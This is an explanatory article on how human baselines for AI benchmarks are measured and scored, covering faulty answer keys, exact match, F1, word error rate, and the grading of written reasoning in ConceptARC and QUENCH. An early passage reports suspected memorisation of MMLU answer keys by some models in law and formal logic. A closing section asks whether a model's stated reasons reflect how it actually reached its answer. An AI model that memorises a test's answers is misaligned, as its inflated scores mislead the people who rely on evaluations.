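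The experts didn't always agree on whether a question contained an error. Kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. The 57% figure would therefore probably change somewhat with different reviewers.

A faulty answer key limits the score that anyone can honestly reach. Someone who knew the right answer to every virology question could still score no more than about 67%. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on those without faults. Removing the faulty questions also moved the largest Llama 3.1 model from 16th place to a tie for first.

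For MMLU as a whole, the limit would be 93.5% if nobody could score on any faulty question. The real limit is a little higher, because people can still pick the expected answer when a question is unclear or has two right answers. The o1 model's 92.3% in 2024 was so close to this limit that MMLU could hardly have distinguished it from a better model. A score well above the limit would suggest that a model had memorised the answer key. Gema and colleagues suspect some memorisation in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

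The errors also make MMLU's expert estimate of 89.8% too high for a fair comparison, because the exams it was based on presumably had correct answer keys. Someone who got 89.8% of the sound questions right and none of the faulty ones would score 84% on MMLU. Guessing randomly on the faulty questions would raise that to about 86%. This problem doesn't arise when people answer the same items as the model, because a wrong key then lowers both scores.

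Error rates for other benchmarks vary widely, partly because researchers look for errors in different ways. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 GSM8K problems at random and examined those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key. It found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2% of the sample. The true rate may be higher, because this method misses any error that o3 shared with the key. Still, 2% is far below the 42% that Stanford HAI cites, which supports the suspicion that the higher figure describes only the most doubtful items.

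*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. An automated audit flagged 279 of its 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors, and physicians agreed with the audit in all seven of their reviews. Even if those cases were chosen at random, so small a sample would be compatible with only about 65% of the flags being right, which would put the error rate near 17%.

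Corrections to an answer key don't by themselves give its error rate. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* came from questions that one system had answered confidently but, according to the key, wrongly. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but the key is bound to have a higher error rate on such questions than on the whole test. To estimate the overall rate, a team should have experts check a random sample of items, including those that everyone got right.

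### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers have often treated agreement between people as the highest score a model could achieve. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* proposed that it approximates an upper bound. This sounds plausible, since a model can hardly match people's answers when those answers differ.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree 68% of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time, or 12 percentage points more.

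A model trained on imperfect labels can also agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who followed the same rule but often departed from it at random. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels and repeated the simulation 100 times. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, but the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35, because it had learned the rule and applied it consistently.

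In ARFBench, for example, both experts got the same 23 questions wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 11 of those correctly, although its overall accuracy was well below theirs. Guessing among five options would have produced about five correct answers, so at least some of the 23 questions were answerable.

Low agreement is still a useful warning. In simulations by Richie and colleagues, the model tended to do worse when the annotators agreed less. If people disagree because the items are ambiguous or the answer key is unreliable, a model's score on those items won't mean much either.

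A model that scores above the rate at which people agree also isn't necessarily more accurate than they are. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) trained models to label recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Specialists usually agree on 82% to 88% of such recordings, but models could exceed that rate on one well-known dataset. The study attributes this to a single team having labelled the dataset, so that a model could learn the team's habits, including its mistakes. To tell whether such a model reads the recordings better than a specialist or only imitates one team, researchers need labels from other specialists or, better, evidence of what happened to the patients.

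## Scoring answers that people write or transcribe differently

A model trained on one team's labels can also learn how that team writes its answers, such as whether dates start with the day or the month. Participants seldom get that practice, so they may know an answer but lose the mark for how they wrote it. Software that only compares text would reject every participant's answer in this table.

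| Cause | Participant's answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | grey | gray |
| Date format | 14/3/1932 | March 14, 1932 |
| Units | 2 hours 35 minutes | 155 minutes |
| Extra words | It's Canberra | Canberra |
| Copying slip | 115, copied from a note that reads 155 | 155 |
| Someone else's typing | 50, typed by an assistant who misheard "fifteen" | 15 |

A model could make a copying slip like the participant's, but the misheard "fifteen" lowers the participant's score because of the assistant's mistake. Models can also lose marks for format, for instance when a chatbot replies in full sentences or a model lays out a ConceptARC grid incorrectly. But a developer can train a model on thousands of correctly formatted examples, while most participants see only a page of instructions.

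### One answer under four scoring methods

Suppose a question asks when a bridge opened. The reference answer is "14 March 1932", and Ruth writes "On the 14th of March, 1932."

Exact match accepts an answer only if its text equals a reference answer. Ruth's doesn't, so she scores zero.

Normalization rewrites both answers in a standard form before comparing them. Common rules change everything to lower case and delete punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Ruth's answer becomes "on 14th of march 1932" and the reference becomes "14 march 1932", so she still scores zero. A special rule for dates would make the two match, but rules only cover the variations that somebody anticipated.

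Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words and numbers, which are called tokens. Precision, $P$, is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in answer} + \text{tokens in reference}}$$

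After normalization, Ruth's answer has five tokens and the reference has three. They share "march" and "1932", so her F1 is 4/8, or 0.5. If a question has several reference answers, the scorer uses whichever gives the highest F1.

The remaining method is to have a person or a language model judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. A careful judge would give Ruth full marks.

| Answer | Exact match | Exact match after normalization | F1 | Careful judge |
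|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March, 1932. | 0 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| On the 14th of March, 1932. | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Right |
| 14 March 1923 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | Wrong |

The answer with the wrong year gets a higher F1 than Ruth's correct one because F1 counts all shared words equally, however much they matter. F1 is therefore a poor way to decide whether a single answer is right, but across a whole test it can show that exact match is too strict.

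### SQuAD's human baseline

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of text from the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) collected at least three crowdworkers' answers to each question in the test set. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and used the others as references. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

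Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to phrases that one person included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair scores zero on exact match and 0.67 on F1. The two overall scores imply that answers without an exact match had an average F1 of about 0.43, so many of them partly matched a reference, but some probably shared few or no words with it.

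People lost the most points where it was unclear how much text to select. On SQuAD's development set, questions set aside for use while building models, their F1 was 95.4% when the answer was a person's name and 82.4% when it was a verb phrase. On ReCoRD, where people fill a gap with a name from the text, the two measures are almost equal. *ReCoRD* (2018) reports a human exact match of 91.31% and an F1 of 91.69%.

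The scoring also gave people fewer chances to match, because a person's answer was usually compared with two references and a model's with three. Suppose half of all people would write "monsoon trough" and the other half the longer phrase. A person would then have a 75% chance of matching at least one of two references. A model that chose between the phrases in the same way would have an 87.5% chance of matching at least one of three, so it would score 12.5 points higher on such questions without being any better at reading.

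Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, acknowledge that scoring a single person probably underestimated human accuracy. For SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question. They scored the majority answer, breaking ties in favour of shorter answers, and human performance was 86.9% on exact match and 89.5% on F1. Exact match and F1 can differ only on the answerable half of the questions, where the gap is about five points, compared with nine in SQuAD 1.1.

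Several human scores now exist for the original type of SQuAD question.

| Human baseline | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, SQuAD 1.0 | 77.0% | 86.8% |
| Crowdworkers, SQuAD 1.1 | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| *NewsQA*'s measurement | Not given | 80.7% |
| Miller and colleagues' participants | Not given | 95.1% |

*NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, says only that it used a different method. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest score. Three of the researchers practised on 500 questions, comparing their answers with the references, and then answered about 1,000 more. They point out that the crowdworkers had received no feedback and didn't know how much detail SQuAD's answers usually include. Practice may explain much of the improvement, but the researchers were also more motivated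 than most crowdworkers.

### "Better than humans at reading"

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft both announced that their models had beaten people on SQuAD. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) gives the exact-match scores as 82.44 for Alibaba, 82.650 for Microsoft and 82.304 for people. On a test of 9,533 questions, those leads amount to about 13 and 33 questions, which is small enough to be due to chance.

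The models beat the human score only on the measure that penalises differences in wording more heavily. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), no model passed the human F1 until September 2018. For about eight months, whether the best models were "superhuman" at SQuAD depended on which of its two official measures one used. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2018) rejected the headlines for another reason, quoting SQuAD's creator as saying that even primary-school reading exercises are harder.

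Models later clearly outscored the crowdworkers. Tedeschi and colleagues put the best system's lead on SQuAD 1.1 at 8.3 points of exact match, but they also think the human figure is probably too low. On Wikipedia passages, the three practised participants scored 95.1% on F1, level with XLNet, the best model that Miller and colleagues tested. XLNet fell behind on similar questions about Amazon product reviews, scoring 81.7% against the participants' 92.1%, so it had not caught up with practised people on reading in general.

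### Reworded answers in DROP

An official scorer with its own normalization rules can still reject correct answers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, tested the scorer for DROP, a reading test with many counting and arithmetic questions. They took 12 answers that had received full marks and changed only the regional spelling or the date format. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%, so only four of the 12 were still marked correct.

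F1 fell much less, to 77.2%. The six date changes didn't lower F1, because word order doesn't affect the overlap. The six spelling changes lowered it by 45.7 points on average, because F1 counts "color" and "colour" as different words.

The original answers scored 100% because Nayeem and Rafiei started with 23 candidates and dropped the 11 that did not receive full marks in their original form. The audit therefore shows that the scorer can reject correct answers, but not how often it does so in practice. Even for rewordings of this type, the estimated fall in exact match is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 92 points.

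These errors probably don't affect all participants equally. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that vary between countries. Depending on the benchmark, between 62% and 94% of those they found followed American conventions. If the scorer doesn't accept the alternatives, a baseline from students in London could be lower than one from equally able students in Chicago.

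Accepting every variant spelling would also cause errors. When Nayeem and Rafiei reworded answers to another test, TruthfulQA, they had to discard three reworded answers that changed the spelling of Flavor-Aid, because it is a brand name. A rule that treats "flavor" and "flavour" as the same word needs an exception for names.

### Word error rate

Transcribing speech might seem to avoid these problems, since the right answer is whatever the speaker said. But people can write down the same words in different ways. The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

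$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the transcriber replaced (substitutions), $D$ the number left out (deletions) and $I$ the number added (insertions). $N$ is the number of words in the reference transcript. The scoring software lines up the two texts to give the fewest errors.

Suppose the reference is "we are going to meet at nine on Friday", and a transcriber writes "we're gonna meet at five on Friday then". "We're gonna" replaces four words with two, which counts as two substitutions and two deletions. "Five" is another substitution and "then" is an insertion. Six errors divided by the nine words in the reference gives a word error rate of 67%.

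If normalization first expands "we're" and "gonna", only two errors remain and the rate drops to 22%. One of them, the wrong time, would make somebody miss the meeting, but it counts the same as the stray "then".

### Two human error rates for the same calls

For years, researchers cited a human word error rate of 4% on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues found that the figure came from a "personal communication" whose original source they couldn't establish (*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, 2016). So they measured the human rate themselves, on a standard test set of calls from Switchboard and from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

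Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week. One week, its researchers added the test calls without saying what they were for. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. The corrected transcripts had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's speech-recognition system had rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers announced that it had reached "human parity".

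Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the human error rate of 5.9% was high, so they measured it again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, each transcribed the same test set, and a senior transcriber checked the results. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%.

| Transcripts | Switchboard | CallHome |
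|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcripts | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, average before checking | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| IBM's three transcribers, average after checking | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Choosing the best transcriber lowered IBM's human error rate by only 0.2 points on Switchboard and 0.6 on CallHome. Checking the transcripts lowered each average by about half a point. Together, these steps could account for most of the difference between the two companies on Switchboard, but not on CallHome, where IBM's transcribers averaged 3.4 points below Microsoft's rate even before anyone checked their work.

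*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) describes other differences between IBM's and Microsoft's transcription processes. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and had studied the conventions of the reference transcripts. They listened to the calls about 12 to 18 times in all, including the checks. They could also hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's transcribers worked from short clips of one speaker, as Microsoft's system did. Stolcke and Droppo think that hearing the whole conversation may have helped a lot on CallHome, where friends and relatives use unfamiliar words and leave much unexplained.

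Saon and colleagues trace the CallHome difference mainly to missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Some of the missing words may have been repetitions. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compares two sets of Switchboard transcripts and finds that transcribers often miss words that speakers repeat or correct.

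Scoring also affected the results. Both companies cleaned up the human transcripts before scoring them. IBM removed punctuation and had the scorer ignore laughter and unfinished words. Microsoft chose its rules partly by trial and error, which Stolcke and Droppo admit was "cheating" in the transcribers' favour.

Even so, IBM's best transcriber lost marks on CallHome for writing the name "Bentsy" as "Benji" ten times and for writing "oh" 28 times where the reference had a hesitation such as "uh". These errors added almost 0.2 points to the transcriber's error rate. Microsoft's system deleted all hesitations from its output because including them could only add errors under the scoring rules, but the transcribers' output had no such adjustment.

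Careful transcribers also disagree about what to write. Zayats and colleagues cite a study that found disagreement rates of 4.1% to 4.5% between very careful transcripts and 9.6% between quick ones. About 95% of the disagreements between careful transcripts were judgement calls, about contractions and rapid speech for example. When error rates are close to 5%, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point may therefore depend more on writing conventions than on how well anyone heard the call.

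### What became of human parity

Microsoft's system beat the company's human baseline by 0.1 points on Switchboard (about 20 words) and 0.3 points on CallHome (about 65 words). Stolcke and Droppo found that neither difference was statistically significant. The same system was 0.7 points behind IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard and 4.2 points behind on CallHome. Saon and colleagues concluded that their own, slightly better system had not reached human parity either.

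Both human baselines are legitimate, but they support different claims. Microsoft's shows that in 2016 a machine could match the routine work of a commercial transcription service on short clips, which matters to companies that buy such transcripts. IBM's shows that skilled people with more time and context still did much better on informal calls. Stolcke and Droppo call human error a "moving target", since a team could always hire more transcribers or let them confer. Anyone who claims parity should report how much effort the transcribers put in.

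Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by using the human transcripts as a control. The system's error rate was 7.5% on the four speakers it had not heard before and 5.9% on the rest. The human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's speech, showed the same pattern, with error rates of 7.7% and 6.0%. Those four speakers were therefore probably harder to understand, although four is a small sample.

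### Comparing error rates with human judgement

*mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026) tested how well word error rate identifies the mistakes that matter. Software from six companies transcribed 4,270 utterances from people phoning an AI banking agent in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin. One native speaker of each language then rated a sample of the transcripts (1,847 across the five languages) without knowing which company's software had produced them. The raters marked an error as significant if it changed the meaning or misspelled something like a name or an account code.

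Li and Ray compared these ratings with several automatic methods, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance.

| Method of flagging a transcript | Kappa | Flagged transcripts with a significant error | Significant errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the reference, raw text | 0.10 | 19% | 100% |
| Any difference after rule-based normalization | 0.26 | 27% | 100% |
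| Any difference after normalization by a language model | 0.53 | 46% | 95% |
| Language-model judge, after the same normalization | 0.78 | 86% | 76% |

Without normalization, about four in five flagged transcripts had no significant error. Flagging only transcripts above a threshold word error rate worked better, but even the best threshold gave a kappa of only 0.33 on raw text and 0.67 after the language model normalized it. The judge agreed most closely with people, although it missed about a quarter of the significant errors. It did almost as well on raw text, with a kappa of 0.76, so most of the improvement came from judging meaning.

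The language model that normalized the transcripts was given the reference transcript, because a written "52" might stand for "fifty-two" or "five two". This also let it remove real mistakes, and it rewrote 12 of the 263 transcripts with significant errors (4.6%) to match the reference.

Word error rate was most misleading when callers gave details such as email addresses and codes. One wrong character in an email address counts as a single word error but makes the address useless. Utterances with such details had a lower normalized word error rate than the others (15.0% compared with 18.7%), yet the judge found significant errors in 28.6% of them, compared with 17.0% of the others.

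The kappas measure agreement with only one person per language, and all the transcripts came from machines. A team scoring human transcripts or written answers should check its own method in the same way before relying on these figures.

### Auditing answers marked wrong

A team can find out how much its scoring has distorted a human baseline by checking a sample of the answers marked wrong. It should do the same for the models it compares with people.

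1. Decide in advance what counts as equivalent. For example, accept any unambiguous date format, and accept a number without its unit if the question specifies the unit.
2. Draw a random sample of perhaps 100 answers marked wrong from the people and another 100 from each model. Include some answers marked right, because a lenient scorer can also accept wrong ones.
3. Shuffle the answers and hide who or what wrote them.
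4. Have two raters independently label each answer as right, wrong or unclear, and ask a third person to settle disagreements.
5. Compare typed versions of spoken or handwritten answers with the recording or the page. Correct the typist's mistakes but leave the participant's own slips.
6. Add the missing reference answers or normalization rules, then rescore every person and model. Publish the scores from before and after.

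If rescoring everything by hand would take too long, the sample is enough to estimate a corrected score:

$$\text{corrected score} = s + (1-s)f - sg$$

Here $s$ is the original score, $f$ is the share of answers marked wrong that were actually right, and $g$ is the share marked right that were actually wrong.

Suppose people score 70% and a model scores 80%. An audit finds no wrong answers among those marked right, but finds that 25% of the people's answers marked wrong, and 5% of the model's, are right. Correcting these errors raises the people's score to 77.5% and the model's to 81%, so the model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 3.5. If the audit sampled only 100 of the people's answers marked wrong, the true share that are right could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. That uncertainty alone means the model's lead could be anywhere from about one point to six.

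## Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

An audit of the marking shows whether an answer is right, but not how the person reached it. Some studies also grade explanations, because a right answer can come from luck or a shortcut that will fail on the next item, and someone who reasons soundly can still make a slip and get the answer wrong. The first item on the invented test, which asks for the number of minutes from 22:40 to 01:15, can produce all four combinations of right or wrong answer and sound or faulty reasoning.

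| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A: "80 minutes to midnight, then 75 more." Answers 155 | B: "90 minutes to midnight, then 65 more." Answers 155 |
| **Wrong answer** | C: "80 minutes to midnight, then 75 more." Answers 145 | D: "140 minutes to midnight, then 75 more." Answers 215 |

In cell B two mistakes cancel out, and in cell C the person adds wrongly at the end. Ines may have reached 215 by the route in cell D.

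The success rate is A + B. Reasoning accuracy, the share of attempts whose explanation meets the study's standard, is A + C. So

$$\text{success rate} - \text{reasoning accuracy} = B - C$$

Reasoning accuracy is lower than the success rate whenever B is larger than C. In practice, B also includes right answers with a missing or unclear explanation, because a rater can't accept reasoning that isn't written down. People who reason well but don't write much of it down can therefore score much lower on reasoning than on answers.

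### Grading the rules in ConceptARC

ConceptARC has 480 puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) graded the solvers' written rules as well as their grids. They tested three leading models of 2025. For the human results, they used unpublished data from the benchmark's makers, who had shown the puzzles as images to Prolific participants and paid them about $12 to $15 an hour.

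The raters called a rule "intended" if it used the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the examples some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, and a participant wrote that. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the grids as numbers standing for colours, and its rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This happens to fit the examples, so the raters called it unintended. One rater classified each rule and a second reviewed it. The team discussed disagreements until they agreed.

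The table shows how the raters classified the rules that came with correct grids. The models could run Python code.

| | People (images) | o3 (text) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | Claude Sonnet 4 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 73% | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| *Of correct answers:* | | | | |
| Intended rule | 74.0% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Unintended rule | 3.2% | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% |
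| Incorrect rule | 4.1% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Not classified | 18.8% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

The human success rate is calculated over attempts rather than puzzles. The raters classified 2,456 human rules, about five per puzzle, while each model made one attempt per puzzle. At least one person gave the intended rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles, so people can solve nearly all of them the way their designers meant.

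### How much of the gap is missing writing

If only confirmed intended rules count, people's reasoning accuracy is 0.73 × 0.74, or 54% of all attempts, which is 19 points below their success rate. Counting the unclassified rules as well raises reasoning accuracy to 68%.

About 14 of the 19 points therefore come from gaps in recording, where the person drew the right grid but wrote no rule or one that the raters couldn't interpret. The other five come from reasoning that fell short of the study's standard, with two from unintended rules and three from incorrect ones. Reasoning may account for somewhat more than five points, since people who had guessed would have had little to write. If the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect as often as the classified ones, it would account for between six and seven.

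All of these figures leave out cell C, because the benchmark's makers didn't collect rules for wrong answers. In some of the 27% of attempts that failed, people must have had the right idea but misplaced a square in the grid. If the unclassified rules were as good as the rest, people's reasoning accuracy would exceed 73% if they had the intended rule in more than about 24% of their failed attempts. That is plausible, because o3 stated the intended rule in 27.6% of its failures when it worked from images, as people did.

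The models did give rules for their wrong answers, so both of their scores are available.

| | Success rate | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 58% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 scored 20 points higher than Claude on its answers, but the two were level on reasoning. When the puzzles were given as images, all three models reasoned correctly about more puzzles than they solved. Beger and colleagues found that o3 misread or misdrew part of about half of the image puzzles, often by getting the size of the grid wrong.

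Beger and colleagues conclude that people use the intended ideas considerably more often than models do. Their evidence is that 7% of people's correct answers had unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 27% of o3's. But o3 had to supply a rule in every answer, while nearly a fifth of people's correct answers had no usable one. If all of those answers were also based on unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, so the conclusion is probably right, but the missing rules weaken the evidence for it.

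The result also depends on what counts as good reasoning. Beger and colleagues treat an unintended rule as a sign that the solver missed the idea behind the puzzle, not as an error. Accepting any rule that fits the examples would pass 94% of o3's correct answers and between 77% and 96% of people's. People also couldn't exploit the numbers that stand for colours, because they saw only the colours. Nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if they were given numbers.

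### Why people explain right answers badly

Luck is the most obvious reason someone might get the right answer without finding the rule. A blind guess will hardly ever produce an entire correct grid, but some ConceptARC puzzles have only a couple of plausible answers. In one, the answer is almost certainly a line either at the top or on the right, so someone who guesses between the two will be right about half the time.

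Luck matters more on multiple-choice tests. Suppose everyone either knows the answer or guesses among four options. If people have a success rate $s$, the share who know the answer is

$$\frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A success rate of 65% would then mean that people knew 53% of the answers and guessed another 12% correctly. Perfect grading of their explanations would give a reasoning accuracy of 53%, provided no one lost marks for poor writing.

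People may also see an answer without being able to say how, as when they recognise a shape at a glance. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for AI systems that have to argue for their answers. A system may correctly predict the next word of a document without being able to list all the patterns behind its choice. A team can distinguish a person's intuition from luck by giving them more puzzles with the same rule, since someone who was only lucky should not keep getting them right.

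Other explanations are poor because participants had no reason to write good ones, for example when pay depends only on time or correct answers. Asking for less and making writing part of the task helps. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), 100 adults each answered six items on paper in a quiet room at Princeton University, with no time limit. They briefly explained every answer, right or wrong, so the researchers could fill in all four cells of the table.

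Participants' wording can also make their reasoning hard to score. Some ConceptARC participants began with instructions such as "Press the Copy button", which describe the editing tool rather than the puzzle. Speech can capture more reasoning than writing. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recorded Prolific participants thinking aloud while solving problems. Of 1,365 transcripts, the researchers excluded only 19 for containing no attempt at reasoning, and the rest had a median length of 326 words. They also had 836 transcripts from wrong answers, whereas ConceptARC has no such evidence for wrong answers. But their test for keeping a transcript was easy to pass, and a long transcript can still be unclear.

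Asking people a question again can help explain why they got it wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people a second try at the items they had missed, then asked them to justify their choice in writing. Someone who repeats the mistake and defends it probably has a mistaken idea, while someone who corrects it may only have slipped the first time. But if each item has two options, someone who guessed wrong and guesses again has a 50% chance of getting it right and appearing to have slipped.

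### Quiz answers and rationales in QUENCH

The human test for QUENCH shows how instructions and marking scales can distort reasoning scores. *QUENCH* (Khan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 quiz questions that hide the names of people, places or things behind letters such as X. The researchers gave 20 of them to 18 students, who had to name each X and explain how the clues led to it. Students found both parts hard, and the highest scores were only about 30%.

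Students were instructed on the form to write "NA" for both the answer and the rationale if they had no idea. A student who had understood two of three clues but couldn't name X might well have written "NA", and that partial reasoning would be lost. Asking "What did you work out, even if you have no answer?" would have captured some of it.

The scales also differed. For the models, a jury of language models marked answers right or wrong but rated rationales from 1 to 5, and the published rationale scores appear to be the average rating divided by five. The worst rationale therefore scores 20%, while a wrong answer scores zero, which can exaggerate how much better a model reasons than it answers. Google's small Gemma model scored 36% on answers and 54.8% on rationales, a gap of about 19 points. Rescaling the ratings so that the lowest is worth zero cuts its rationale score to 43.5% and the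 gap to less than eight points.

Some of the remaining gap may be real. In a sample of 100 GPT-4 predictions, Khan and colleagues counted 17 with a correct rationale but a wrong answer. However, GPT-4 wrote its rationale in a separate step after answering, so it could have revised its reasoning, and another tally in the same paper lists only five wrong answers that the rationale corrected.

Khan and colleagues noticed that questions about India were harder for the students to answer, but the students' rationales for them were more often rated highly. They suggest that the reasons may be easier to write once someone knows the answer, but they draw no broad conclusion from so few participants.

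### Whether raters agree about reasoning

A reasoning score also depends on the raters. To test how well raters agree, Beger and colleagues had four people independently classify 192 ConceptARC rules. Pairs of raters agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.70. That is good enough for comparing large groups of rules, but a single label is less certain.

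Raters can agree much less about reasoning than about answers. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied 12 language models solving mathematical word problems in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the transcripts for one fault, where a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers graded 179 of them. They and Claude agreed almost perfectly on which answers were right (kappa 0.93), but barely more than expected by chance on which wrong answers had the fault (kappa 0.09).

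A second group of native speakers regraded the 142 wrong answers, and the two groups' kappa was 0.66, which suggests that the fault was not too vague to grade. That figure leaves out 21 answers that the second group found unclear, and counting them all as faulty would lower it to 0.47. Both groups also saw the same worked example, which may have led them to share a narrow reading of the definition.

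Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions as the people. Claude's kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same answers. Claude's original instructions defined the fault more broadly, gave no example, and told it to look for evidence of every fault in every transcript. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions. A team that had checked Claude against only one group of people would probably have blamed the definition of the fault.

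Some of the disagreement between Claude and the people came from the questions. In the Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems, the translation omitted the words saying that certain puppies had spots. The text then supported an answer of 11%, but the answer key gave 89%. Under its original instructions, Claude found the reasoning fault in 27 of the 32 transcripts for these versions, while the two groups of people found it in four and eight. A faulty key can make people's explanations look bad in the same way, so raters should be free to report that the question is wrong.

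Half of the failures showed signs of more than one fault. The grading software recorded only the first one it found, and swapping the order of two checks changed the most common recorded fault for 11 of the 12 models. Anyone who publishes a breakdown of why people failed should let raters choose several reasons. Otherwise, the order of the list may determine which reason appears most common.

Recchia and colleagues measured how well experts can spot bad reasoning and say what is wrong with it. The table covers only flawed material. A flaw counts as matched if one expert's description of it agrees with another's.

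| Material | Experts flagged it as flawed | Experts' descriptions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about whether a program works | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 81.6% | 58.7% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | 89.7% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The two columns are equal for Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar, where the written rules usually determine what the mistake is. In law and programming, experts often knew that something was wrong but described a different problem. The surgery figures are based on only 39 flawed sentences and combine the views of three clinicians.

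Experts did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons, where their descriptions matched in 26.4% of 314 cases. Such arguments correspond to cell B, the right answers with unsound reasoning that graded explanations are supposed to expose. If raters overlook these flaws, the measured reasoning accuracy will be too high, whereas missing explanations make it too low.

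The 26.4% figure probably understates the experts' ability. A language model judged whether two descriptions matched, but an argument can contain several flaws, so two experts may describe different ones and both be right. Raters have an easier job when they mark short explanations against a list of acceptable reasons, as the ConceptARC raters did with the designers' own rules.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

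Raters can judge an explanation correctly and still learn little about how the person found the answer. Ines may have remembered from a quiz that Mercury is the nearest planet on average, then worked out an argument because the form required one. Her argument could be sound, and she might believe she had reached the answer that way.

A model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's rule described the grid it had produced, and it did in 92% to 98% of the cases they could assess. When the grid is correct, a match is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because any rule that solves the task describes the correct grid. A match is stronger evidence when the grid is wrong, because the rule and the grid must be wrong in the same way, but it still shows only that the two are consistent. The human data contain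 no rules for wrong grids, so this stronger check can't be done for people.

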